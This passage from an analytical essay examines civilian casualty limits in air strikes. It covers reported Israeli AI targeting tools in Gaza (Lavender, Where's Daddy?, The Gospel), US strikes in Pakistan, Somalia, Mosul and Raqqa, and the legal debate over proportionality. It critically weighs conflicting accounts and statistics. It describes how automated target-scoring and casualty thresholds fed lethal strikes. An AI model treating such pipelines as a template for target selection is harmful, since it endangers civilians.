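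This does not match the orders exactly. Twenty and five are official levels but 15 is not, and the drop to five does not appear among the orders Kingsley describes. The high command may have set 20 as the most that mid-ranking officers could approve, while one headquarters or intelligence unit worked to a lower number. Officers may also have rounded or misremembered, or one account may leave out an order.

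B.'s complaint about the limit of five shows that whether a strike fell within the limit depended heavily on where the military chose to attack. Suppose a fighter lives with six relatives, and seven neighbours live upstairs. A strike that destroys the building at night would kill an estimated 13 civilians. It would be allowed under a limit of 15 or 20, but would need a superior's approval under a limit of 10 or 5. If officers wait until the fighter is walking down an empty street, the estimate may be zero, and any limit would allow the strike. Raising the limit meant the military did not have to find such a moment.

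### Lavender, Where's Daddy? and The Gospel

According to the officers, Lavender scored how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and someone had to choose the score at which a person counted as a member. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, but B. said the total changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers defined the term broadly, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. On days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores.

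The reported error rate of 10 per cent comes from a check made about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on the list and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The military then gave officers sweeping approval to use the list.

If the rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate is rough because, with a sample of 300, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 7 to 13 per cent, or about 2,500 to 4,900 people. The rate also applies to one cut-off, and would normally be higher with a lower one. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so the number of people listed is not the number of strikes.

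One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or a year's work for 18 or 19 people. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who had taken over a fighter's old phone.

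Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. The officers said it was easier to find people there than at a military site, and that attacks usually came at night with the family present. The programs and the casualty limit therefore worked together:

1. Lavender gave a person a score above the cut-off.
2. An officer made a brief check and put the person under tracking.
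3. Where's Daddy? reported that the person had come home.
4. Officers estimated how many civilians were in the building, often with the phone-based model.
5. If the estimate was within the limit, they could attack without asking a superior.

A fixed limit saved time at the last step. Without one, an officer would have had to judge how much each junior fighter mattered and weigh that against the lives of the people in the house, or call someone who could. According to Abraham's sources, setting the limit in advance helped the military produce targets in bulk.

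The target might also leave before the bombing, as in the failed strike on the money changer. The civilian estimate could then be correct and the strike within the limit, even though no military target was there.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marked buildings as targets, as Lavender marked people. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* said that it helped create "a mass assassination factory". Common Dreams cites a report that the military used it to produce 100 targets in one day. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that these three programs and the phone-based tool all use faulty data and inexact approximations.

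The military also adopted Lavender because it was short of vetted targets. According to Israel Hayom, it turned to a new AI system after using up its existing database of them. At that point, officers had permission to attack thousands of low-ranking fighters but did not have their names and addresses.

### What the Israeli military replied

The IDF rejected this description of Lavender in replies to the Guardian, which published the officers' account alongside +972. It called the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each proposed target independently.

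Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that combines phone records, contacts and locations and then ranks people by the result could fit both descriptions. Whether analysts really made the independent examination is a question of fact, because an order can require one while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

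Three of the officers Kingsley interviewed said that some units took a person's presence on Lavender's list as enough to confirm that the person was a fighter. In January 2025, the IDF replied that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It pointed out that three people out of more than 100 had made the claim, and said it could not check what anonymous witnesses knew. Kingsley had also presented the practice as limited to some units. The broader claim, that the whole military relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, comes from Abraham's six sources.

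The military denied that it had given "sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians in every strike. It wrote that its regulations may require higher approval when estimated civilian casualties pass a threshold, but that each commander must still decide whether the attack is proportionate. It said the adjustments after 7 October had to suit battles in which small units fought at close quarters and senior officers struggled to keep control. It also said it had not delegated some decisions.

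| | Kingsley | Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for a low-ranking fighter early in the war | 20 | 15 or 20, with a drop to 5 | No number given |
| Meaning of the limit | Authority to risk that many deaths | Permission, with little further weighing | A threshold for higher approval |
| More than 100 civilians endangered | On a few occasions, for Hamas leaders | For several individual commanders | Never for a single commander alone |
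| A Lavender listing as sufficient proof | In some units | Usual in the first weeks | A breach of protocol |

In its replies, the military does not deny that thresholds existed or that it changed them, and it gives no alternative to the figure of 20. Its account matches American doctrine, in which a limit determines who decides, but Abraham's sources said many officers treated the limit as permission.

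One way to find out would be to count how often mid-ranking officers turned down strikes with civilian casualty estimates below 20. If they rejected a third as disproportionate, that would support the military's description, while a rate near zero would support the officers' account. Wald and Corn criticize the New York Times for leaving out attacks that commanders cancelled or suspended, but they do not say how many there were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

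In its January reply, the military also addressed the phone-based estimates, which it had earlier discussed only in general terms. It called the published account "partial and flawed" and claimed "high accuracy rates" for its methods, but gave no figures. It confirmed that officers could not use more careful methods in some phases of the war.

### Later strikes in Gaza

Reports on later operations contain fewer numbers. In June 2024 Israeli forces rescued Noa Argamani and other hostages from a Hamas-controlled area, and a vehicle carrying them got stuck. Israeli sources acknowledged that officers made more mistakes about nearby civilians than they would have if the operation had gone to plan. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the officials involved still avoided hitting civilians "beyond a certain volume". The phrase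 suggests that they were still following some limit, but the article does not say what it was or who set it.

On 29 October 2024, a strike in Beit Lahia, in northern Gaza, killed between 40 and 70 people. The National reported that an Israeli officer had told the BBC off the record that the target was a Hamas spotter with binoculars. The military said publicly that a precise strike had hit Hamas fighters. If the rules of January 2024 still applied, a strike on a spotter that was expected to kill that many people would have needed special permission. But a former Israeli pilot told The National that the bomb had probably brought down the whole building by mistake. If so, the expected death toll may have been low enough for the strike to be approved easily, and the actual toll doesn't show what limit was in force.

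### Testimony from 2026

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, presented new testimony from inside the military. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One officer described hundreds of cases of hearing a television or a crying baby, knowing from the sound that a family was at home, and then clearing the strike.

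The directors conclude that killing civilians was itself the aim. The testimony is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that officers often knew roughly who would die and approved the strike anyway. A casualty limit above zero allows this, so advance knowledge alone does not show what the officers or their superiors wanted. But the officer who cleared those strikes did give a motive: "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

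The film is only partly independent of the earlier reports. Abraham wrote the Lavender article, and some of the 24 soldiers had already given testimony for his investigations. Where the film and the article agree, the same people may be repeating what they said before. Kingsley's investigation is a better check on both because it also used military records.

The military complained that it could not answer specific allegations because the film-makers had not shown it the film before release. Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that pilots sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The newspaper also repeated its earlier reporting that when the military sets a number of acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, strikes within that number are never approved automatically. Unlike the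 formal replies, this report describes a number tied to the target, much as Abraham's sources did.

Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film presents a system for reducing casualties as deliberate killing, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt is strongest about the high command's intentions. An intelligence officer who estimated how many people were in houses can reliably describe the estimates and the limit, but may not know why a general set the limit at 20.

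In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A per-strike limit makes this easier, because each file can show a civilian casualty estimate below the limit while nobody has to approve the total. The daily cap of 8 October was the only reported order that would have required someone to look at the total.

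None of these accounts gives a casualty limit for Israeli strikes in Lebanon or Iran. Wald and Corn cite the killing of Hezbollah commanders in Lebanon as an example of how valuable such targets can be, but they do not say how many civilians officers were allowed to endanger to reach them. The Gaza limits are not a reliable guide to those in either country, because the high command changed them several times within four months in Gaza alone.

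## Do higher limits lead to more civilian deaths?

A higher casualty limit lets officers approve strikes that endanger more civilians on their own authority, but it adds deaths only if some of those strikes would not otherwise have happened. To measure the effect, a researcher would need the estimate of civilian deaths for every proposed strike, the limit in force, the decision, and the number of civilians killed. The extra deaths would be those in strikes with estimates between the old limit and the new one, excluding strikes that superiors would have approved anyway.

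Neither the United States nor Israel has published such records. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that public casualty data also don't show how many civilian deaths commanders considered acceptable in a given strike. Researchers therefore compare death tolls before and after a change in the rules, and have to work out what else changed at the same time.

### A stricter rule in Pakistan

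The closest thing to a test comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan. The Bush administration had required "reasonable certainty", which allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013 President Obama announced a standard of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, which is in effect a limit of zero. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, studied the change using strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Officials told them that the standard had taken hold about two years before the announcement, so they compared the periods before and after July 2011. Their totals, which use the midpoint of low and high estimates, also allow a split at the announcement:

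| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

Civilian deaths fell from 11.9 a month before July 2011 to 1.7 afterwards, while strikes fell from 5.2 a month to 3.2. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, deaths would still have dropped to about 7.3 a month, so fewer strikes explain a little under half of the fall in deaths. A strict limit could cause both changes by blocking some strikes and making others safer.

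To separate the rule's effect from the general trend, Raman and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly deaths before July 2011 and another to those after, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. They estimate that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month. But under their most cautious calculation of the error, none of their main estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When they used 48 months of data on each side instead of 22, the estimated drop shrank to about 8.5 deaths a month. They also chose July 2011 partly by searching the data for a sharp break, which tends to make the gap look larger.

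Better equipment and more trained staff could instead explain the fall in deaths per strike. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, the United States was buying more capable drones in those years, training more operators, and hiring more analysts and linguists. Such gradual improvements would fit the continued fall after 2011, but so would a rule that officials phased in over two years.

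The new standard also required near certainty about the target's identity, a continuing threat to Americans and no feasible way to capture the person. The study is therefore moderately good evidence that the restrictions together saved lives, but it cannot show how much the limit on civilian deaths contributed.

### Mosul and Raqqa

Chris Woods of Airwars told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that "the lower the NCV, the better the outcome for civilians". The war against Islamic State seems to support him. American commanders began with a limit of zero for most targets and loosened their rules in 2015 and again in late 2016. In March 2017 the coalition killed at least 1,470 civilians in Iraq, according to Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*. That was the deadliest month in Airwars' records until the war in Gaza.

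By then, however, the coalition was fighting inside Mosul, and it moved on to Raqqa later that year. During the four-month battle there, it fired 30,000 artillery rounds into the city, and Airwars counted 2,556 civilian deaths, 956 of them in attacks where responsibility was disputed. Deaths would probably have risen as the fighting reached crowded streets, even if the limit had not changed.

The Airwars analysis gives no coalition total for the months just before the late-2016 change, so it cannot show how sharply deaths rose afterwards. Its one earlier figure is for January 2016, a few months after the first loosening, when coalition attacks killed nine children in Syria. Later, in Raqqa, at least 394 children died in four months, nearly 100 a month. One month is a poor baseline, and commanders loosened the rules again in between. Still, the January 2016 figure suggests that the first loosening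 alone did not cause deaths on the later scale.

Many of the deaths in March 2017 also came from attacks that a commander could not have approved alone under any reported limit, had the toll been foreseen. The reported limits for Iraq were 5 or 10, but Airwars lists 26 incidents that month in which at least 20 civilians died, with a combined toll of 1,075. Either superiors gave special approval or the planners did not expect so many deaths. In the Mosul strike of 17 March, the general in charge did not know that more than 100 civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and without better information even a lower limit might not have stopped the strike.

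Woods may still be right for a different reason. He argues that civilian harm falls when the message from leaders is clear, and a staff that knows its commander wants no civilian deaths may look harder for civilians. The Pentagon could test this by comparing strikes made under different limits in the same city during the same weeks. Its records may allow that comparison, since some of the higher limits in this war reportedly applied to a single city block for a few hours.

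### Gaza in October 2023

Kingsley reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times the number in any comparable period since the group began its work in 2014.

Its researchers collect reports in local languages, social media posts and photographs, establish where each attack happened and list the names of the dead. Several people review each case, and the group's comparisons use its lowest estimates. The method has three consequences for any comparison:

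- Airwars leaves out strikes that harmed no civilians, so its records cannot give the average number of deaths per strike.
- It counts a dead person as a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. It found evidence of a dead fighter in only 26 of 606 incidents, and some fighters may have gone unrecognised.
- It could name 90 per cent of the dead in Gaza but only 4 per cent in Mosul, so its records for Mosul may be less complete.

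The 606 incidents come from an analysis of 7 to 31 October that Airwars made in August 2024, when it had yet to publish about 200 more from the same weeks. They killed at least 5,139 civilians. Subtracting the group's totals for incidents with 20 or more deaths from those with 10 or more gives this comparison:

| Civilians killed in one incident | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
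| 10 to 19 | 20 incidents, 258 deaths | 130 incidents, 1,783 deaths |
| 20 or more | 26 incidents, 1,075 deaths | 65 incidents, 2,146 deaths |

Gaza had 6.5 times as many incidents in the lower band but only 2.5 times as many in the upper one. A limit of 20 expected deaths could produce this pattern, because it let mid-ranking officers approve strikes only in the lower band. The pattern is only suggestive, since the table shows actual deaths rather than expected ones.

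The pace of bombing explains part of the death toll in Gaza. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs on Gaza in the first week, more than 850 a day, while the coalition's highest known total for a single day in Raqqa was 500. Incidents with at least ten deaths made up just over a third of deadly incidents in Gaza and just under a third in Mosul. This suggests that the larger number of deadly attacks contributed more to Gaza's higher toll than the number of deaths in each attack did.

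People were also living closer together. Airwars found that extended families typically gathered in whichever home or apartment block seemed safest. Civilians killed in October 2023 died alongside an average of 14 relatives, compared with eight in the ten-day campaign of May 2021. Israeli limits were lower in earlier campaigns, so the increase is consistent with higher limits leading to more deaths, but crowding alone could have caused it.

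The effects of other changes are harder to separate from those of the limit. Israel had widened its list of targets to include junior fighters, and it used bunker-busting bombs that could bring down apartment buildings. It also gave fewer warnings. In The Cipher Brief, Wald and Corn accept that the military used telephone calls and small warning munitions on roofs less than before, though they regard those earlier measures as extraordinary.

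Using a heavier bomb or giving no warning raises the number of people an officer should expect to kill. If the estimate rises from 4 to 15, a superior must make the decision under a limit of 5, but the officer can still make it under a limit of 20. Some of the deaths from heavier bombs and fewer warnings may therefore have happened only because the limit was high.

Wald and Corn cite the scale of the war to justify the higher limit, but that scale would also explain many of the deaths. A campaign against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters would have killed more civilians than earlier rounds of fighting under almost any limit. Comparing the weeks before and after 5 November 2023, when the high command halved the limit for many junior fighters, would avoid part of this problem. But in August 2024, Airwars still had more than 6,000 later incidents to research and review.

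### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, tests the arrival of AI, not a change in the casualty limit. It compares the two years before December 2017, when Maven's image recognition reached Somalia, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, which come from Airwars:

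| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance, since the earlier share, one in seven of 64 strikes, was only about nine strikes.

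The Trump administration had also loosened its restrictions on strikes in Somalia in March 2017, CounterVortex reports. Strikes in part of the country no longer required near certainty that civilians would be safe, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. American strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year, according to Purkiss (2018), and most of that year had passed before Maven was introduced.

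Looser rules could therefore explain the figures at least as well as AI could. The rules took effect in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Splitting the same records at March 2017 would test the effect of the rules better, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of a numerical limit.

Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. The article's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced civilian harm, is sound. The death counts are also in dispute. In 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020), although the command's own documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians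 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

A case from Syria shows how AI can lead to an additional strike even when the limit doesn't change. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If the commander believed all three were fighters, they would not have counted towards any estimate of civilian casualties.

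Somalia could have provided another test after Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions again. American forces carried out a record 124 strikes there in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). But US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates that year, DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so researchers would have to rely on outside counts.

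### Can a strict limit cost lives?

David Deptula argues that a limit of zero prolongs a war and gives the enemy more time to kill. If he is right, such a limit could reduce civilian deaths from air strikes but increase civilian deaths overall.

In the invented list of 100 targets, raising the limit from 0 to 5 adds an average of three expected civilian deaths for each added target. A limit of zero therefore leads to more civilian deaths than a limit of 5 if sparing those targets results in more than three deaths per target that strikes would have prevented. For a move from 10 to 20, the break-even point is 15 deaths per target. Deptula's argument is therefore much stronger against a limit of zero than against a limit of 10.

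Some evidence suggests that strikes can protect people. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* links the American drone programme in Pakistan to nine to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, down from about 21 a month in the year before. But the study examines the effect of having a programme, not of loosening its limit. It also finds that damage from strikes explains only part of the decline, and that insurgents' anticipation of the programme played a large part. A programme with a strict limit might keep much of that anticipation effect.

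The main results of *Double Standards* concern civilian deaths and the precision of strikes, not later attacks by militants. They don't justify co-author Lushenko's claim that reducing civilian deaths from counterterrorism strikes involves no trade-off with security. Civilian deaths can also make a war worse, and CNA, an American research organisation, argues that they fuel threats to the United States.

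To test Deptula's claim, researchers would have to trace what happened at the targets that a limit protected. American officers chose not to strike seven Islamic State headquarters in Raqqa because of the people nearby. Researchers could try to establish how many killings the group directed from those buildings before it lost them, and how many a strike would have prevented. They would also have to ask whether another weapon would have worked. Deptula himself once used 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive to attack Iraqi missile systems parked beside mosques.

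### Did officers treat the daily cap as a quota?

Michael Schmitt worried that Israeli officers might treat the cap of 500 endangered civilians a day as a quota to fill. Wald and Corn reject the idea that Israel's thresholds worked as quotas, and write in The Cipher Brief that commanders cancelled or suspended numerous attacks they had the power to approve. But they are discussing the limits on individual strikes, not the daily total that worried Schmitt.

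Cancelled strikes would be evidence against a quota only if officers did not replace them. An officer trying to use up a daily allowance can cancel one attack and approve another. Better evidence of a quota would be daily casualty estimates that clustered just below 500, or a rush of approvals late on quiet days.

There is no evidence that Schmitt's concern came true in the two days the cap lasted, though it is a reasonable warning about how people respond to targets. Recorded deaths averaged about 206 a day from 7 to 31 October, and Airwars counted at least 420 on the worst day. These counts are incomplete and cover actual deaths, whereas the cap applied to expected ones. But even after the high command lifted the cap, no day's minimum count reached 500.

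### How much of the Gaza toll could the limit explain?

Raising the American limit might have changed little, since Lloyd Austin reportedly granted every request to exceed it. In Gaza, by contrast, an intelligence officer said that a limit of five made it very difficult to bomb family homes. This account indicates that the limit prevented strikes, so the higher limit probably led to more civilian deaths.

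The Airwars figures give a rough idea of how many deaths a higher limit could account for. Suppose that every pre-strike casualty estimate in October 2023 was accurate, that each incident was a single strike, and that superiors would have refused every request to exceed a lower limit. A limit of 20 rather than 9 would then account for about 1,783 of the 5,139 recorded deaths (35 per cent), which occurred in incidents that killed 10 to 19 people. Even compared with a limit of zero, it would account for about 58 per cent. The remaining deaths were in incidents that killed 20 or more, nearly all of which would have needed special approval under the limit of 20 too.

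The true share would be lower if superiors granted some of the requests. It would be higher if strikes that killed 20 or more people fell within the limit because officers expected far fewer deaths, which is likely given the phone model's errors.

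## Can a preset number satisfy the law of proportionality?

A preset casualty limit can be consistent with the proportionality rule if officers still judge whether each strike below the limit is proportionate. If they approve a strike simply because the estimated civilian casualties are under the limit, nobody has applied the rule. Defenders and critics of the Israeli limits in Gaza could both accept this, and they disagree mainly about whether officers made that judgment.

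### A rule about who decides

Charles Wald and Geoffrey Corn published the strongest defence in The Cipher Brief, in reply to Kingsley's investigation. They argue that a casualty threshold determines only who decides on a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. The threshold reserves the riskier decisions for senior commanders, who have more experience and a wider view of the operation. An officer deciding on a strike below it must still apply both legal rules.

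On this account, raising a limit from 5 to 20 civilian casualties changes who may approve a strike with an estimate of 12, but not whether the strike is lawful. Wald and Corn add that no manual sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths for each type of target, and that the law requires only a reasonable judgment in the circumstances. The Israeli order of 7 October 2023 therefore cannot by itself prove that any strike broke the law.

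Wald and Corn treat Israel's decision to keep some limits as a sign of its commitment to precautions. But if a threshold only determines who can approve a strike, keeping one is weak evidence that the strikes below it were lawful. And if senior review protects civilians, as they argue, raising the limit removed that protection from every strike with estimated civilian casualties between the old limit and the new one.

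Lawyers dispute whether the precautions rule's duty of "constant care" covers all military operations or only attacks. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, favour the wider view. On that view, a high command would have to consider civilians when it sets the limit, so a critic could challenge the order that raised the limit as well as the strikes that followed.

### One number for every junior fighter

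The main objection is that the law requires a judgment about each attack, and a single number for a whole class of people can replace that judgment. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, explains why armies wanted the number. Comparing lives with military gain resembles a problem in moral philosophy, and commanders need rules they can apply under the stress of battle. Lattimer quotes a senior American commander who described the NCV as a way to "objectively quantify proportionality". An officer who uses it that way is relying on it to judge whether an attack is proportionate, not only to decide whose approval to seek.

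Military advantage varies within a class of targets. One junior fighter may be about to fire a missile at troops, while another is a part-time driver asleep at home, but a limit of 20 covers both. Wald and Corn themselves write that an enemy's value can vary substantially with the person's function and links to other operations, which is a good reason not to judge proportionality by the same number for every junior fighter.

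A preset number based on the typical case is a reasonable starting point, because a headquarters with lawyers and several days to think may judge the value of an ordinary fighter better than a tired officer can. But the law concerns the advantage expected from each particular attack, so someone still has to check whether the target is typical.

According to Lattimer, one of the main concerns about NCVs was that an upper limit obscured the duty to avoid or minimise any civilian harm. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. If the estimate is 8 civilian casualties and the limit is 10, an officer who starts from the limit may stop there, without considering precautions such as checking whether the target will be alone tomorrow.

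### Did officers still weigh each strike?

The choice between the two arguments depends on whether officers made a separate judgment about every strike below the limit. If they did, Wald and Corn's description is right and the objection is much weaker. If they didn't, the limit replaced the legal test, whatever the written orders required. The Israeli military and Abraham's sources give conflicting accounts of what officers did.

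In *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, the American lawyer Wright (2012) draws on service as a legal adviser at a division headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008. Wright found that American practice relied almost exclusively on the rules of engagement when assessing targets and proportionality, and that training rarely encouraged lawyers to apply the treaty or customary rules first. Wright attributed this to cursory instruction and thin manuals, and believed that commanders and staff acted in good faith.

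This is one person's experience of an earlier war, but it makes the critics' account more plausible. It suggests that rules of engagement can unintentionally displace the legal question, even in a force with many lawyers.

Military records could show better than testimony whether officers weighed each strike or treated the preset limit as permission. A useful test would compare approved targets at different levels of expected civilian deaths. If officers weighed each strike, those expected to kill 15 civilians should involve more important targets than those expected to kill 2. If they treated a limit of 20 as permission, the mix of targets would look much the same from 1 to 20 expected deaths and then change abruptly. This test would be better than counting rejected strikes, which would miss the bad proposals that planners dropped earlier, and it would not require agreement on the correct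 number of deaths.

### A minor target and a decisive one

Under a limit of 10, an officer could face a decision about striking a lookout whose death would make almost no difference to the fighting, with eight civilians in the building. If even some Taliban leaders were too minor to justify significant civilian deaths, as Schmitt and Widmar argue, this strike is very probably unlawful. Wald and Corn would say that the officer must refuse it, and their critics would reply that the officer might never think to refuse. The limit doesn't protect the civilians here, because eight is below it and nobody else has to be involved, so they depend entirely on one officer's judgment.

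Now suppose the target is a commander directing an offensive, whose death would probably halt it, and the estimate is 14 civilian deaths. This exceeds the limit, so the decision goes to a superior, who may lawfully approve the strike. This case favours the defence of preset limits. If the answer comes too late, the attacker loses a lawful opportunity but breaks no rule, because proportionality never obliges anyone to attack.

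A limit set too low sacrifices military advantage, and one set too high lets a single officer approve unlawful strikes. The legal objection to a preset number is weak when the limit is zero and every strike expected to kill a civilian goes to a superior. It is strongest against a high limit for the least important targets, which Israel reportedly adopted in October 2023.

The Israeli strike on Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 shows how hard it is to judge proportionality when the likely civilian toll is far above any ordinary limit. Lattimer reconstructs what planners could have known. The United Nations had registered over 110,000 refugees in the camp's 1.4 square kilometres, and the strike caused extensive destruction across at least 2,500 square metres. At that density, about 196 people would live in that area, or 98 if half had fled. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed.

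An Israeli spokesman said the bombs were aimed between the buildings to destroy tunnels, and that the collapse of nearby buildings "cannot be avoided". Lattimer answers that the estimate of civilian casualties should include those from a foreseeable collapse. Lattimer is right, and the simple calculation above supports the claim that the estimate should have been very high.

Lattimer's comparison with American practice is weaker. The article first describes Israel's tolerance as several times that of the United States and Britain, but later as "several orders of magnitude" greater. The first description is more accurate, since 126 deaths is about four times the American limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden. An attack that exceeds another country's limit is also not necessarily excessive, because limits reflect policy as well as law.

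### A thousand approved strikes

If officers approve 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill six civilians and each lawful on its own, the expected total is 6,000 deaths. Lattimer writes that the proportionality test applies to an individual attack, so no officer applying it has to compare 6,000 deaths with what the campaign achieved. Lattimer also repeats a description of the battles for Mosul and Raqqa as "death by a thousand proportional strikes".

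If gains and harms add up, a thousand proportionate strikes produce a proportionate total. But the gain from each strike may shrink. Killing the first hundred fighters might cripple a unit, while killing the last hundred might achieve little because the group has dispersed or recruited replacements. Suppose each of 1,000 strikes would kill one fighter and six civilians, and a fighter's death is at first worth accepting ten civilian deaths, then one fewer after every hundred strikes. With a fixed limit of 10, all 1,000 strikes go ahead. If the command updates the limit, it drops to 5 after the 500th strike, and officers need a superior's approval for the other 500. Up to 3,000 of the 6,000 civilian deaths then depend on the superior's decision.

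The harm from each strike may also grow over time. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes how power cuts disrupt water supplies and hospitals, and how damaged roads restrict access to food. A wound that doctors could treat in the first week may be fatal in the seventh. The article, published on the organisation's law and policy blog, argues that attackers must consider such indirect and delayed effects before they strike. A casualty limit usually counts only the people the weapon itself may kill or injure. A strike on an unstaffed power station could therefore meet a limit of zero and still cause many deaths.

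Lawyers disagree about which indirect harms an attacker must count. The Pentagon's law of war manual excludes remote harms because they are hard to predict, while Schmitt and Schauss would include any indirect harm that an attacker can foresee. Under their approach, an officer in the seventh week should count the closed hospital when judging the next strike. The existing rule can therefore deal with some cumulative harm if officers keep updating their estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, but a number fixed at the start of a war does not reflect later changes in either.

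Another problem arises if the attacker adds up the benefits of many strikes but not the deaths. American doctrine, as Wright quotes it, allows commanders to balance harm and advantage target by target or "in an overall sense against campaign objectives". If the attacker records every strike as helping to defeat the enemy, someone should weigh the campaign's total civilian harm against that benefit. Wright argues that the doctrine already departs from the prevailing view, under which advantages that appear only in the long term don't count.

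An attacker can also stay under a preset limit by splitting one attack into several. If three fighters live in different parts of an apartment complex, each with nine civilians nearby, a single attack on all three has an estimate of 27 civilian casualties and exceeds a limit of 20. Three attacks an hour apart have estimates of nine each, so one officer can approve them all.

A separate body of law governs how much force a state may use in self-defence, and it can restrain a whole war. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013) examines a state that answers a series of bombings with a large campaign that attacks only military targets but will probably harm more civilians than the bombings did. It is up to the government to judge whether that response is excessive, a question that does not arise when an officer checks one strike against a limit of 10.

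Officers may also become less likely to object as the total rises. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises Slovic and Cohen's argument about "psychic numbing", in which each life seems less important as deaths mount. They recommend formal decision analysis to counter it. This is a reason to fix some numbers in advance, particularly a total that forces a review. Israel's short-lived daily cap could have served that purpose.

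### Doubt about who is in the house

An officer rarely knows for certain who is in a building. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that 20 civilians are sheltering in a house and a 70 per cent chance that it is empty. Schmitt and Schauss describe three ways legal experts would treat this uncertainty.

| Approach | Civilians weighed | Who decides under a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount the harm by its probability | 6 | The officer |
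| Count expected harm in full and ignore speculative harm | 20 if a 30 per cent chance is enough to "expect" it, otherwise 0 | A superior, or the officer |
| Count only harm that is more likely than not | 0 | The officer |

Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, took the second approach. The experts who wrote the *Harvard Manual* on air and missile warfare took the third. Schmitt and Schauss prefer the first. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full restricts attackers too much, while ignoring it disregards a real danger to civilians. They write their framework as

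Σ (V<sub>civ</sub> × P<sub>cd</sub>) excessive relative to V<sub>de</sub> × P<sub>de</sub>

The left side of the formula multiplies the value given to each civilian or civilian object at risk by the probability of harm, then adds the results. The right side multiplies the value of the effect the attacker wants by the probability of achieving it. Schmitt and Schauss stress that the formula is a way to organise one's thinking and that commanders should not apply it mechanically.

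Discounting is the most sensible of the three, because the other two can count a serious risk as zero. But the resulting figure of 6 looks the same as an estimate for a house where six people are certainly asleep, so the officer should see the range as well as the average. If another drone pass could show whether the 20 people are there, the precautions rule may require it before anyone weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

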